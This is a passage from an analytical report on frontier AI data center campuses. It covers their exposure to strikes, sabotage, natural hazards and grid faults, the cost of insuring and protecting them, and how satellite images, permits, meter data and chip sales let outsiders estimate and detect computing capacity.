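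MAIM also conflicts with the case for better physical protection. If vulnerability to attack keeps the peace, a state that moves its AI underground looks as though it is preparing to race. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defences, and limited them by treaty in 1972 so that neither side would feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect large hardened sites to take years to build, which would give rivals time to react. But a country may want such a site simply because its neighbour is firing missiles at it, as the UAE's plans show.

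The 2026 strikes hardly test the theory. Martin expects them to have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind. But they are a warning that one side can be more exposed than the other. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russian policy and Western sanctions kept Russia's at home, so DIESL judged that Russia had more to lose from attacks on data centers. Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers anyway. In a contest over frontier AI, the United States would be more exposed in at least one respect, because the five largest campuses are all on its territory.

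### Insiders and protesters

An employee can damage an AI project without damaging the building. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with an AI model's training. It denied online claims that the incident had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said that its commercial models were unharmed. Such sabotage may stay hidden for longer than a fire, but a developer that has saved copies of the run can return to one from before the interference.

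Outsiders have planned physical attacks too. In 2021 an American court sentenced Seth Pendley to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI had arrested him before he could carry it out.

Peaceful opponents have had more success against campuses that have not been built yet. In August 2025, after protests about water and electricity use, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data center linked to Amazon. The developer then looked for a way to build outside the city. Political opposition like this can delay or move a campus, but it has little in common with sabotage.

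### Who would pay for protection?

The choice of defences depends on the threat. A developer can guard against insiders on its own by vetting staff, limiting access and keeping saved copies elsewhere. Stronger buildings and spare equipment can limit the damage from fires and small attacks. Massed drone strikes are harder to defend against. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026) reports that videos show people or automatic turrets firing at the drones, so Yandex's sites apparently had some protection. Meduza concluded that defences at individual sites cannot repel massed strikes, and that Russia can afford a layered system only around Moscow.

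A company therefore cannot buy complete protection for itself. In the United States, federal law also generally prevents private owners from jamming or shooting down drones, so companies can pay to detect a drone but have to rely on the authorities to stop one.

There are few public figures for the cost of defending a campus. *Cheap drones caused costly damage during the Iran war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the US Army has created a $4.15 billion marketplace in which ten companies offer defences against cheap drones on home soil. That sum covers many kinds of site, yet it is less than a tenth of the $50–60 billion that Jensen Huang gave as the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If hardening such a campus added 5% to its construction cost, the owner would pay an extra $2.5–3 billion. Moving the halls underground could add far more, and a company that wants its chips running within two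 years might care more about the delay than the money.

It seems reasonable for owners to pay for walls, guards and backups, since these protect their revenue. It is less clear who should pay for air defence, because a system that covers a campus also covers its neighbours, and a government may value the country's AI capacity more than any one owner does. But if taxpayers pay, companies have less reason to avoid dangerous locations. Customers will bear some of the cost in any case. The Insider reported that market participants in Russia expected cloud prices to rise after the strikes, partly because of the cost of protecting sites.

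### War-risk insurance

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner has to buy separate cover or accept the risk. Martin notes that this cover has become more expensive in the Gulf, where Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed.

If an insurer charged 1% of the insured value a year, the premium on a $55 billion gigawatt campus would be $550 million. The campus would bring in about $33 billion of rent a year at the rate Google pays SpaceX for 110,000 GPUs, so the premium would take less than 2% of the rent. If the insurer charged 10%, the premium would take about a sixth of the rent, enough to make another country look attractive. A single campus may also be worth more than insurers will risk in one place at any premium.

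In the United States, the federal government shares insurers' losses from attacks that it certifies as terrorism. The programme covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year and generally excludes acts in a war that Congress has declared. At Huang's prices, destroying two fully equipped gigawatt campuses would use up the whole amount. Sabotage by a foreign state could also lead to a long dispute over whether it counted as terrorism or war, and the owner might have to finance rebuilding before the dispute was settled.

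## What accidents and natural hazards threaten a campus, and what would its loss cost?

Accidents and bad weather are much more likely to interrupt a campus for hours or days than to destroy it. Only a tornado, an earthquake, a flood or a large fire is likely to ruin much of the equipment, and there is no public record of that happening at a frontier campus. A developer that lost half its compute would fall back to the level it had about nine months earlier, but one whose largest site held 9% of its compute would fall back little more than a month if it lost that site.

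### Which hazards threaten which campus?

| Hazard | Campuses most at risk | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | New Carlisle, Prometheus, Hyperion | Serious damage to the halls in its path |
| Earthquake | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | Damage at both sites at once |
| Hurricane or flood | Hyperion | Days without power, or lasting damage if water reaches electrical equipment |
| Winter storm | Stargate Abilene | Days of interruption |
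| Heat or drought | Stargate Abilene | Slower computing or hours of interruption |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rates every American county for 18 natural hazards, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Richland Parish in north-east Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion, scores 36.7 out of 100, which counts as very low risk. According to *Richland Parish*, an unofficial copy of the FEMA data, the parish can expect a river flood more than once a year, a tornado every two years and a hurricane every 17 years. Hurricanes usually weaken before they get that far inland, so they are more likely to bring down power lines than to wreck a data hall.

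The low score is a poor measure of the risk to the campus because it partly reflects expected losses in a rural parish, about $2 million a year each from tornadoes and floods, and Hyperion will put tens of billions of dollars of equipment there. First Street, which models climate risk, rated Hyperion's wind risk 6 out of 10, or "major", according to Bisnow's *Data Center Development Races On Despite Mounting Insurance Risks*. New Carlisle and Abilene each scored 3.

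Based on the FEMA figures, the chance of a tornado touching Hyperion is roughly 1% a year. The parish covers about 560 square miles and averages 0.48 tornadoes a year. If a typical tornado travels five miles and the campus is two miles across, about one in 40 of the parish's tornadoes would touch the campus. Most tornadoes are weak and narrow, so the chance of losing several halls is much smaller. Prometheus may be more fragile than most campuses because Meta put some of its chips in tents.

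Memphis lies near the New Madrid seismic zone. The US Geological Survey has estimated a 25–40% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the zone within 50 years, and a 7–10% chance of one as strong as those of 1811 and 1812. An earthquake that strong could break cooling pipes, gas lines and substations across the city. Such an earthquake is the natural hazard most likely to disable two flagship campuses at once, and those two held 87% of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025.

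In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Stargate Abilene in Texas and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Epoch AI estimates that only two of the eight buildings were operating then, with combined computing power equivalent to 255,000 H100s. If both were offline for three days, the lost computing was worth about $37 million at $2 per H100-hour.

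Heat mostly slows a campus down. The Congressional Research Service notes that many chips automatically reduce their speed to avoid overheating, and a closed cooling loop limits the effect of drought. Extreme weather can also lead the authorities to restrict a campus that is working normally. Bove (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Energy Department gave the grid operator PJM emergency authority to cut power to data centers during unusually hot weather. Before a winter storm that January, the government had asked grid operators to make backup generators at data centers and other sites available. The government estimated unused backup capacity nationwide at 35 GW, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026).

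Weather also delays construction. Rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete at a 260 MW campus in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave plans to lease to OpenAI. The work fell 60 days behind, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025).

### Fires and worn-out equipment

Data centers keep large batteries to run the servers until generators start, and lithium batteries can burn fiercely. In September 2025 a battery fire at South Korea's national data center in Daejeon halted government services, Data Center World's *Fire in South Korea, Coal’s Comeback, and Circular Financing* reported. The fire took down more than 600 government systems and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that the government had not copied elsewhere. In 2026 another lithium battery fire, at a data center in New Delhi, affected Google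 and other customers, according to ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб*.

A public register of energy incidents recorded 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). The register probably misses many small incidents, and part of the rise may come from better reporting and the growing number of data centers.

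A fire is unlikely to destroy a whole campus because the halls are usually in separate buildings. Each of Abilene's eight buildings holds about 127,000 H100 equivalents and cost $3.9 billion. A fire that destroyed one would be among the most expensive industrial fires ever, but OpenAI would still have the other seven.

The industry may lose more computing to wear than to fire. The power demand of an AI data center can rise and fall within seconds, which strains batteries, generators and cooling systems. Malik (2026) reported in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that operators have had to replace some batteries after only weeks or months. One person told Malik that gas turbines at SpaceXAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the company had added batteries to reduce the strain.

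One anonymous source involved in financing data centers told Malik that some sites run only about 80% of the time. If so, each loses as much computing in a year as a site that closes for 73 days, though the figure probably describes the worst sites rather than typical ones. By comparison, Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability from a campus planned in West Texas, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

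### How a grid fault disconnects a data center

When a tree or a broken part short-circuits a power line, the voltage nearby drops until automatic switches isolate the line, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Lights may flicker, and even a dip this brief can crash a data center's servers. To prevent that, the data center switches at once to its uninterruptible power supply, a system of batteries or flywheels, and the grid suddenly loses a large customer.

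According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a failed part on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia caused six short circuits in 82 seconds on July 10, 2024, because the line's automatic switches kept trying to reconnect it. Each short circuit lowered the voltage for 42 to 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data centers switched to backup power, although the grid's own protection had worked correctly every time.

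Most of the loss came from a counting rule at many of the data centers, which switched them to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept them there until a person reconnected them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid for hours. The line's reconnection sequence and the counting rule were each reasonable separately, but nobody had designed them to work together.

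A similar event on July 22, 2026, was more than twice as large. After a line failed in Northern Virginia at 7:56 in the morning, data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, PJM reported. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group of data centers to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by almost 3,800 MW, or about 4%. Operators rebalanced supply and demand in nine minutes, and PJM saw no significant effect on reliability.

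Those events involved many data centers, most of them probably running ordinary cloud services. A single frontier campus could cause a similar event. New Carlisle needs about 1,240 MW at its peak (using Epoch AI's default overhead for hyperscalers), close to the sustained loss of 2024.

Some training campuses have no backup power for their GPUs, so a grid fault can stop training. When Microsoft opened Fairwater Atlanta in 2025, it said the local grid was reliable enough to leave out generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs. Microsoft saves money by accepting an occasional stop, because a training run can restart from a saved copy.

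### How a campus can disturb the grid

A campus can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. The chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's power demand can drop and recover with every step. The head of Mainspring Energy told Malik that half the demand of a gigawatt site can disappear and return every few seconds. Mainspring sells equipment to data centers that need steadier power, so it has an interest in emphasizing the problem. But most of the more than three dozen power experts Malik interviewed said the physical strain was evident.

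Repeated swings in power demand are dangerous if they match a frequency at which a generator's shaft naturally twists. Each swing then adds to the vibration, which can damage a power plant far from the campus. Gas turbines at the site do not solve this because they have to absorb the swings themselves. Demand can be smoothed with batteries or with software that gives idle chips meaningless calculations, though these calculations waste electricity.

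### What regulators have required so far

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks them to:

- collect each data center's protection settings and the speed at which its demand can change
- study what would happen if many data centers disconnected together
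- test new sites before they open, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%
- install fault recorders and set up direct communication with data center operators

The companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice. The alert placed no duties on data centers.

On July 16, six days before the record event in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. The draft covers computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). That includes any flagship-size campus on the high-voltage grid. In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to federal regulators (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

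The first set will not include the rule that would have mattered most in Virginia, a "ride-through" requirement that data centers stay connected during short, normal voltage dips. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Texas's own ride-through rules took effect on August 1, 2026.

Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that ride-through lets a disturbance reach further into the building. Some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances, and changing the design can take years. Savalia still thinks operators should agree on ride-through settings with their utilities now. Until they do, planners have to assume that the data centers will disconnect easily, which makes it harder to approve new ones.

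### What the owner and the developer would lose

If a disaster destroys a campus, a developer that has saved copies of its model at another site keeps the model and loses only the training done since the last copy. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 320,000 H100s costs about $1.4 billion at $2 per H100-hour. A developer that sends a copy to another site every hour would lose at most about $640,000 of computing, while one that keeps every copy on the campus would lose the whole $1.4 billion if the disaster struck on the last day. Either developer would also need somewhere else to finish the run.

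The hardware costs far more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate Abilene at $31.2 billion and estimated that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August, when it had 946 MW of IT power. At the same cost per megawatt, its current 1,246 MW would cost about $47 billion.

That loss falls on the owners and their insurers. At Abilene, Oracle would lose the chips and Crusoe would lose the halls. OpenAI would lose the use of both. Insurance may not cover everything. Kirk Chamberlain of the insurance broker HUB told Bisnow that insurers never designed their models for a $20 billion data center in the path of a tornado. Garrett Johnston of Marsh, another broker, said that developers choose sites for their power supply and that insurers have little influence over the decision.

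Abilene's 1,019,000 H100e equal about ten days of global sales at the rate estimated above for the third quarter of 2026, so making replacement chips would not take long. Getting them could take much longer, because other customers have already ordered most of what the factories will produce.

The buildings and electrical equipment would be slower to replace. Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to its first working building and 29 months to full operation. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in under 16 months, partly because it started with an existing building. A rebuild could take longer than the original construction if the owner had to clear wreckage or wait for new transformers.

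### How far would a developer fall behind?

Suppose two developers each have 2,038,000 H100e. The first has half of it at a campus the size of Abilene. The second, like Google, has no more than 9% at any site. Both have been growing 2.6-fold a year, about as fast as the world's AI compute. The immediate setback is the time it took to grow from what remains to what they had:

Setback in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ share remaining) ÷ ln(2.6)

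| | Half at one campus | 9% at the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| Compute lost | 1,019,000 H100e | 183,000 H100e |
| Replacement cost at Abilene's prices | $31.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Immediate setback | 8.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Time to regain the old total from growth elsewhere | 5.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Computing lost before the site is rebuilt, in months of the whole fleet's output | 12 | 1.5 |

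The last row assumes the owner rebuilds on Abilene's original schedule, one or two buildings at a time. At $2 per H100-hour, the lost computing at the large campus would be worth about $36 billion, slightly more than the hardware. The true figure would probably be lower, because newer chips keep making computing cheaper.

Growth at other sites makes a large loss easier to survive. A year after the disaster, even without rebuilding, the concentrated developer would have 2.1 times its original compute instead of 2.6 times, and would be less than three months behind its plan. This holds only if the new chips were going to other sites. SpaceXAI's next big addition is another building at Colossus 2, which the same earthquake could also destroy.

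A developer could also protect its most important work by cutting the rest. Final training runs use a small part of most developers' compute, so a developer that lost half its compute could continue its main run at another site if one was large enough. This would leave less compute for experiments and customers, so a developer with concentrated compute might have to slow its research or limit how much each customer can use its models.

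### How much would renting help?

A developer can replace lost capacity much faster by renting than by building. Anthropic made a deal with SpaceX in May 2026 and was due to start using Colossus 2 in June. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the other campus in the deal, has 276,000 H100e. If the concentrated developer could rent that much capacity immediately, its setback would shrink from 8.7 months to 5.7.

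The developer would need almost four such deals to replace the whole campus. Together they would cover less than 3% of the world's operating AI compute, but most of that compute already has users. At the price Google pays SpaceX, the replacement would cost about $3.4 billion a month. The developer might pay more, because every supplier would know it needed the chips urgently. Depending on its contract, it might be able to stop paying rent for the destroyed campus.

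A developer whose software runs on several kinds of chip has more options for replacing lost computing capacity. Anthropic already uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, so it could replace New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips with other hardware more easily than a developer that had used only one kind. Reserving some capacity in advance, in a different region from the main campus, would also help. Otherwise, after an earthquake in Memphis, SpaceXAI and Anthropic would both be looking for replacements at the same time.

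## What can outsiders and governments see of a campus?

Outsiders can use satellite images, permits and company statements to find a flagship campus, follow its construction and usually estimate its power to within a factor of 1.4. They cannot see what the chips are doing. Governments can learn more from electricity meters, tax files and chip sales, but still little about the models. A secret site the size of one of the five largest campuses is very unlikely, though researchers disagree about how likely much smaller ones are.

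### Finding a campus from public evidence

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Sometimes it knows only which county a site is in. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

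From above, a data hall looks like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by the equipment around the hall: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres to count fans. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

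Permits add details that images can't show. Air-quality permit applications for backup generators or gas turbines often list the number and capacity of the units, the owner's name and the planned number of buildings. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI campuses increasingly install too little backup capacity to keep everything running.

Substations provide another check on a campus's power capacity. In 2024, the local utility published a satellite image of Colossus 1 in Memphis with two substations marked, one of them planned for 150 MW. A third substation of about the same size appeared later, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility announced the same figure in May 2025.

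### From cooling fans to computing power

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing equipment a hall can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

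The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the same units remove.

To estimate the number of chips from a hall's power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the hall contains. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes they are whatever the owner was buying about three months before the hall opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of TPU. It then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, and converts the result into H100e.

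Colossus 2 shows how this works. In an image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers and estimated that they could support 200 MW. The chips were GB200s, which each need about 2.18 kilowatts of IT power and equal 2.53 H100s:

- Capacity per chiller: 200 MW ÷ 121 = 1.65 MW
- Chips: 200 MW ÷ 2.18 kilowatts = 92,000
- AI compute: 92,000 × 2.53 = 232,000 H100e

The figures SpaceX later disclosed in its S-1 come to 239 MW and 278,000 H100e, so the chiller-based estimate is 16% too low. This comparison mainly tests the cooling step, because the power per chip in the calculation also comes from the S-1. For a site with no disclosures, an analyst could also misidentify the type of chip.

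### How accurate are the estimates?

| Site | Estimate from cooling equipment | Comparison figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling | 212 MW, from a permit | −1% |
| Colossus 2, autumn 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW, from the S-1 | −16% |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 850 MW | 946 MW, from the S-1 | −10% |

The Omaha permit gives the flow of cooling water, 144,480 gallons a minute, which standard industry conversions turn into 212 MW.

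Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. But where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same figures, though, so the error at a new site could be larger.

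The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Fairwater Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard halls, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

An estimate is more reliable when it draws on several independent sources. Epoch AI had six for Stargate Abilene. They put each building's facility power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

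Images are better for measuring what exists than for predicting when the rest will open. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five campuses would each reach 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Two of them, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, were still below 1 GW at the end of November 2026, even assuming overhead as high as 40%. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW between April and June, not in February as forecast.

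Company announcements can be much less accurate. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI could see only enough cooling for about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The S-1 supports the lower figure, since the chips disclosed there account for only about 490 MW of IT power by April 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap at a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also postponed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

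Local residents can use the same methods to check whether a company is complying with its permits. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company removed some after complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### Horinger, where there is less to go on

Most of these checks come from the United States, where permits are often online and listed companies must tell investors about large projects. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's size mostly from satellite images and Huawei's chip sales.

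The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for AI chips, which left four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. To find out which were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when a fan is turning because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. Three of the buildings showed signs of operation.

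Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that each building is as full as the wider district, where it reports that about 76% of the racks are in use. This brings the three working buildings to a total of 170 MW. It also assumes that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling four months earlier, almost all of them Ascend 910Cs, which are about three-quarters as fast as H100s.

The resulting estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000, still well inside that interval. The 81,000 figure was 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at the time. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e, so the Horinger estimate is now about 5.5% of that total.

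Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. An analyst who compared only the two sites' power in the summer of 2026 would have overestimated Horinger's compute, putting it at 18% of Colossus 2's. Identifying the chips therefore matters more in this comparison than counting the fans accurately.

Cottier and Bye checked that the estimate was plausible by calculating that it would mean Horinger had used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. But Huawei has published nothing like SpaceX's S-1, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the figure is. The conclusion that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 is safe, because it holds even at the top of the interval. The method would be much less useful for checking whether a site was above or below a precise limit.

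Public statements still helped outsiders. Officials held a ceremony when construction began in 2023, and a local government notice gave the completion date of the fourth building. Huawei was not trying to hide the campus, so Horinger does not show whether outsiders could find a secret one.

### What happens inside the halls

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not directly show the number or type of chips, or how much electricity the chips use. Epoch AI's later results suggest that this was too pessimistic about electricity use, but analysts still have to infer the number and type of chips from purchases or learn them from the owner.

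Outsiders often find it harder to identify who uses a campus than what hardware it contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes Google DeepMind only as a speculative user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns the chips there. At a rented campus, the split between customers can change without any visible work on the site, as it did when Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

Moving fans and steam show that a hall is running, but not how hard. Thermal images could help show this. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out a warm roof or a working substation. But thermal images could not show whether the heat came from training a model, answering customers or selecting advertisements.

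Images of a campus cannot show what a model trained there can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities, and a developer could use the same campus to train a chatbot one month and a system for finding software vulnerabilities the next. To learn what a model can do, a government has to test it or get information from people who have.

### What governments can know that the public cannot

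| Record | Who usually holds it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter readings | Utility | Actual consumption, often hour by hour |
| Load study and supply contract | Utility and state regulator | Planned capacity and dates |
| Tax and tax-break files | Local and state governments | Owner and value of the investment |
| Chip sales, export licences and customs data | Manufacturers and federal agencies | Type and number of chips, buyer and destination |
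| Intelligence | National agencies | Possibly the users and the purpose |

Meter readings are the most useful of these for following a known campus from day to day. They may show whether it is training a model, because a training run makes the site's power demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites research that distinguished training from inference by this rhythm at a data center's own meter, and reports that the method also works further up the grid. The signal would probably be less clear at a campus that runs several jobs at once or does a lot of reinforcement learning, much of which is inference.

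Chip records are better for checking totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a public database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has. A government can learn more from its own export licences or, if it has access, a manufacturer's order book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier.

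No single official sees all these records. The utility that supplies New Carlisle knows how much electricity the campus uses, but it has no reason to know what Anthropic is training there, and a federal agency interested in AI may have no routine access to the utility's data. Privacy law can also restrict the use of meter readings, though Parshall notes that American businesses have weaker protection against searches than households do. Unless the law requires companies to report their clusters, officials have to know which records to request and who holds them.

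Foreign sites are even harder to observe. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from chip purchases and argues that Washington can't know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. It expresses hope that the American government secretly has a better estimate.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into networks and recruit employees, so they may well learn things that no photograph could show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence among six main ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. But it describes the effectiveness of national intelligence as unclear, and a government that relies on a spy often can't show the evidence to anyone else. Images are easier to share, and the International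 Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses them for nuclear inspections.

### Confidentiality agreements

People who live near a planned campus may know less about it than an analyst with a satellite image. Developers often ask local officials, and sometimes utilities, to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) before they discuss a project. They want to keep the future tenant, the financing and the engineering designs confidential, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

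Nondisclosure agreements are common. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had one, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reported that agreements covered four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, and that some officials knew about the projects more than a year before the public did.

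In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group used a public records request to obtain hundreds of pages of correspondence about a project code-named Loon, some of it more than a year old, according to Route Fifty (2025). At a public meeting in Louisiana, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found negligible environmental impact, but that they would not publish the study. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reported that the audience booed.

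Climate XChange's *Transparency State Policy Toolkits for Data Center Regulation* warns that if the utility signs too, its other customers may not find out how much power the campus will need or what it will cost to supply. They need this information most before the state approves the contract, while they can still object.

By July 2026, lawmakers in at least ten states had introduced bills to restrict or ban NDAs in data center deals, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. Wisconsin's bill would still protect trade secrets, which seems a reasonable compromise. A developer can have good reasons to hide a cooling design from competitors, but there seems to be less reason to keep residents from knowing how much water the campus will use.

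NDAs do less to hide a campus from national governments or researchers. They can't stop a satellite from photographing cleared land, and the developer still has to apply for an air permit. The tenant's identity is the detail most likely to stay secret after the data halls open.

### How large could an undeclared site be?

A secret campus on the scale of Abilene would be extremely hard to build. It would need hundreds of acres, two years of visible construction, as much electricity as a million homes use, and about ten days of the world's output of AI chips. Any one of these might have another explanation, but together they would be difficult to mistake for anything but an AI campus.

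Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The equipment at smaller sites looks more like that of a hospital or an office block, which makes them much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Horinger is near the top of that range.

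Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centers.

A site with 10,000 H100e has less than 1% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but it could still complete a substantial training run. At 40% utilisation, it would take about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to detect. Parshall calculates that finishing one within two years would take at least 20,000 H100s and an average of 32 MW. That assumes very efficient use of the chips. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 40,000 H100s.

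More efficient chips will make the problem harder, because satellites detect heat and power equipment rather than computing. A 10 MW site holds the equivalent of about 12,000 H100 chips at the efficiency of Colossus 2, and would hold about 20,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for sites opening in late 2027.

Researchers disagree about what governments should do about smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track chips instead of data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, and hundreds of ordinary data centers use more than that. Parshall is more optimistic about electricity data. Utilities already find illegal loads far smaller than 6 MW, and one in British Columbia cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80% after comparing readings from different points on its network.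 Parshall concludes that grid data could expose even very small stand-alone sites. In other cases inspectors would have to visit, and in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the US government carries out each year.

Chip sales put a rough upper limit on the compute a secret campus could hold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to their owners. They expect that most of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million (5%) unaccounted for. That is as much as Abilene has, but the missing chips probably belong to many small buyers rather than to one secret campus. The limit also rises with sales. If 5% were still unaccounted for in late November 2026, when total sales had reached about 49 million H100e, the gap would be about 2.4 million.

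## What must operators tell the US government about large computing clusters?

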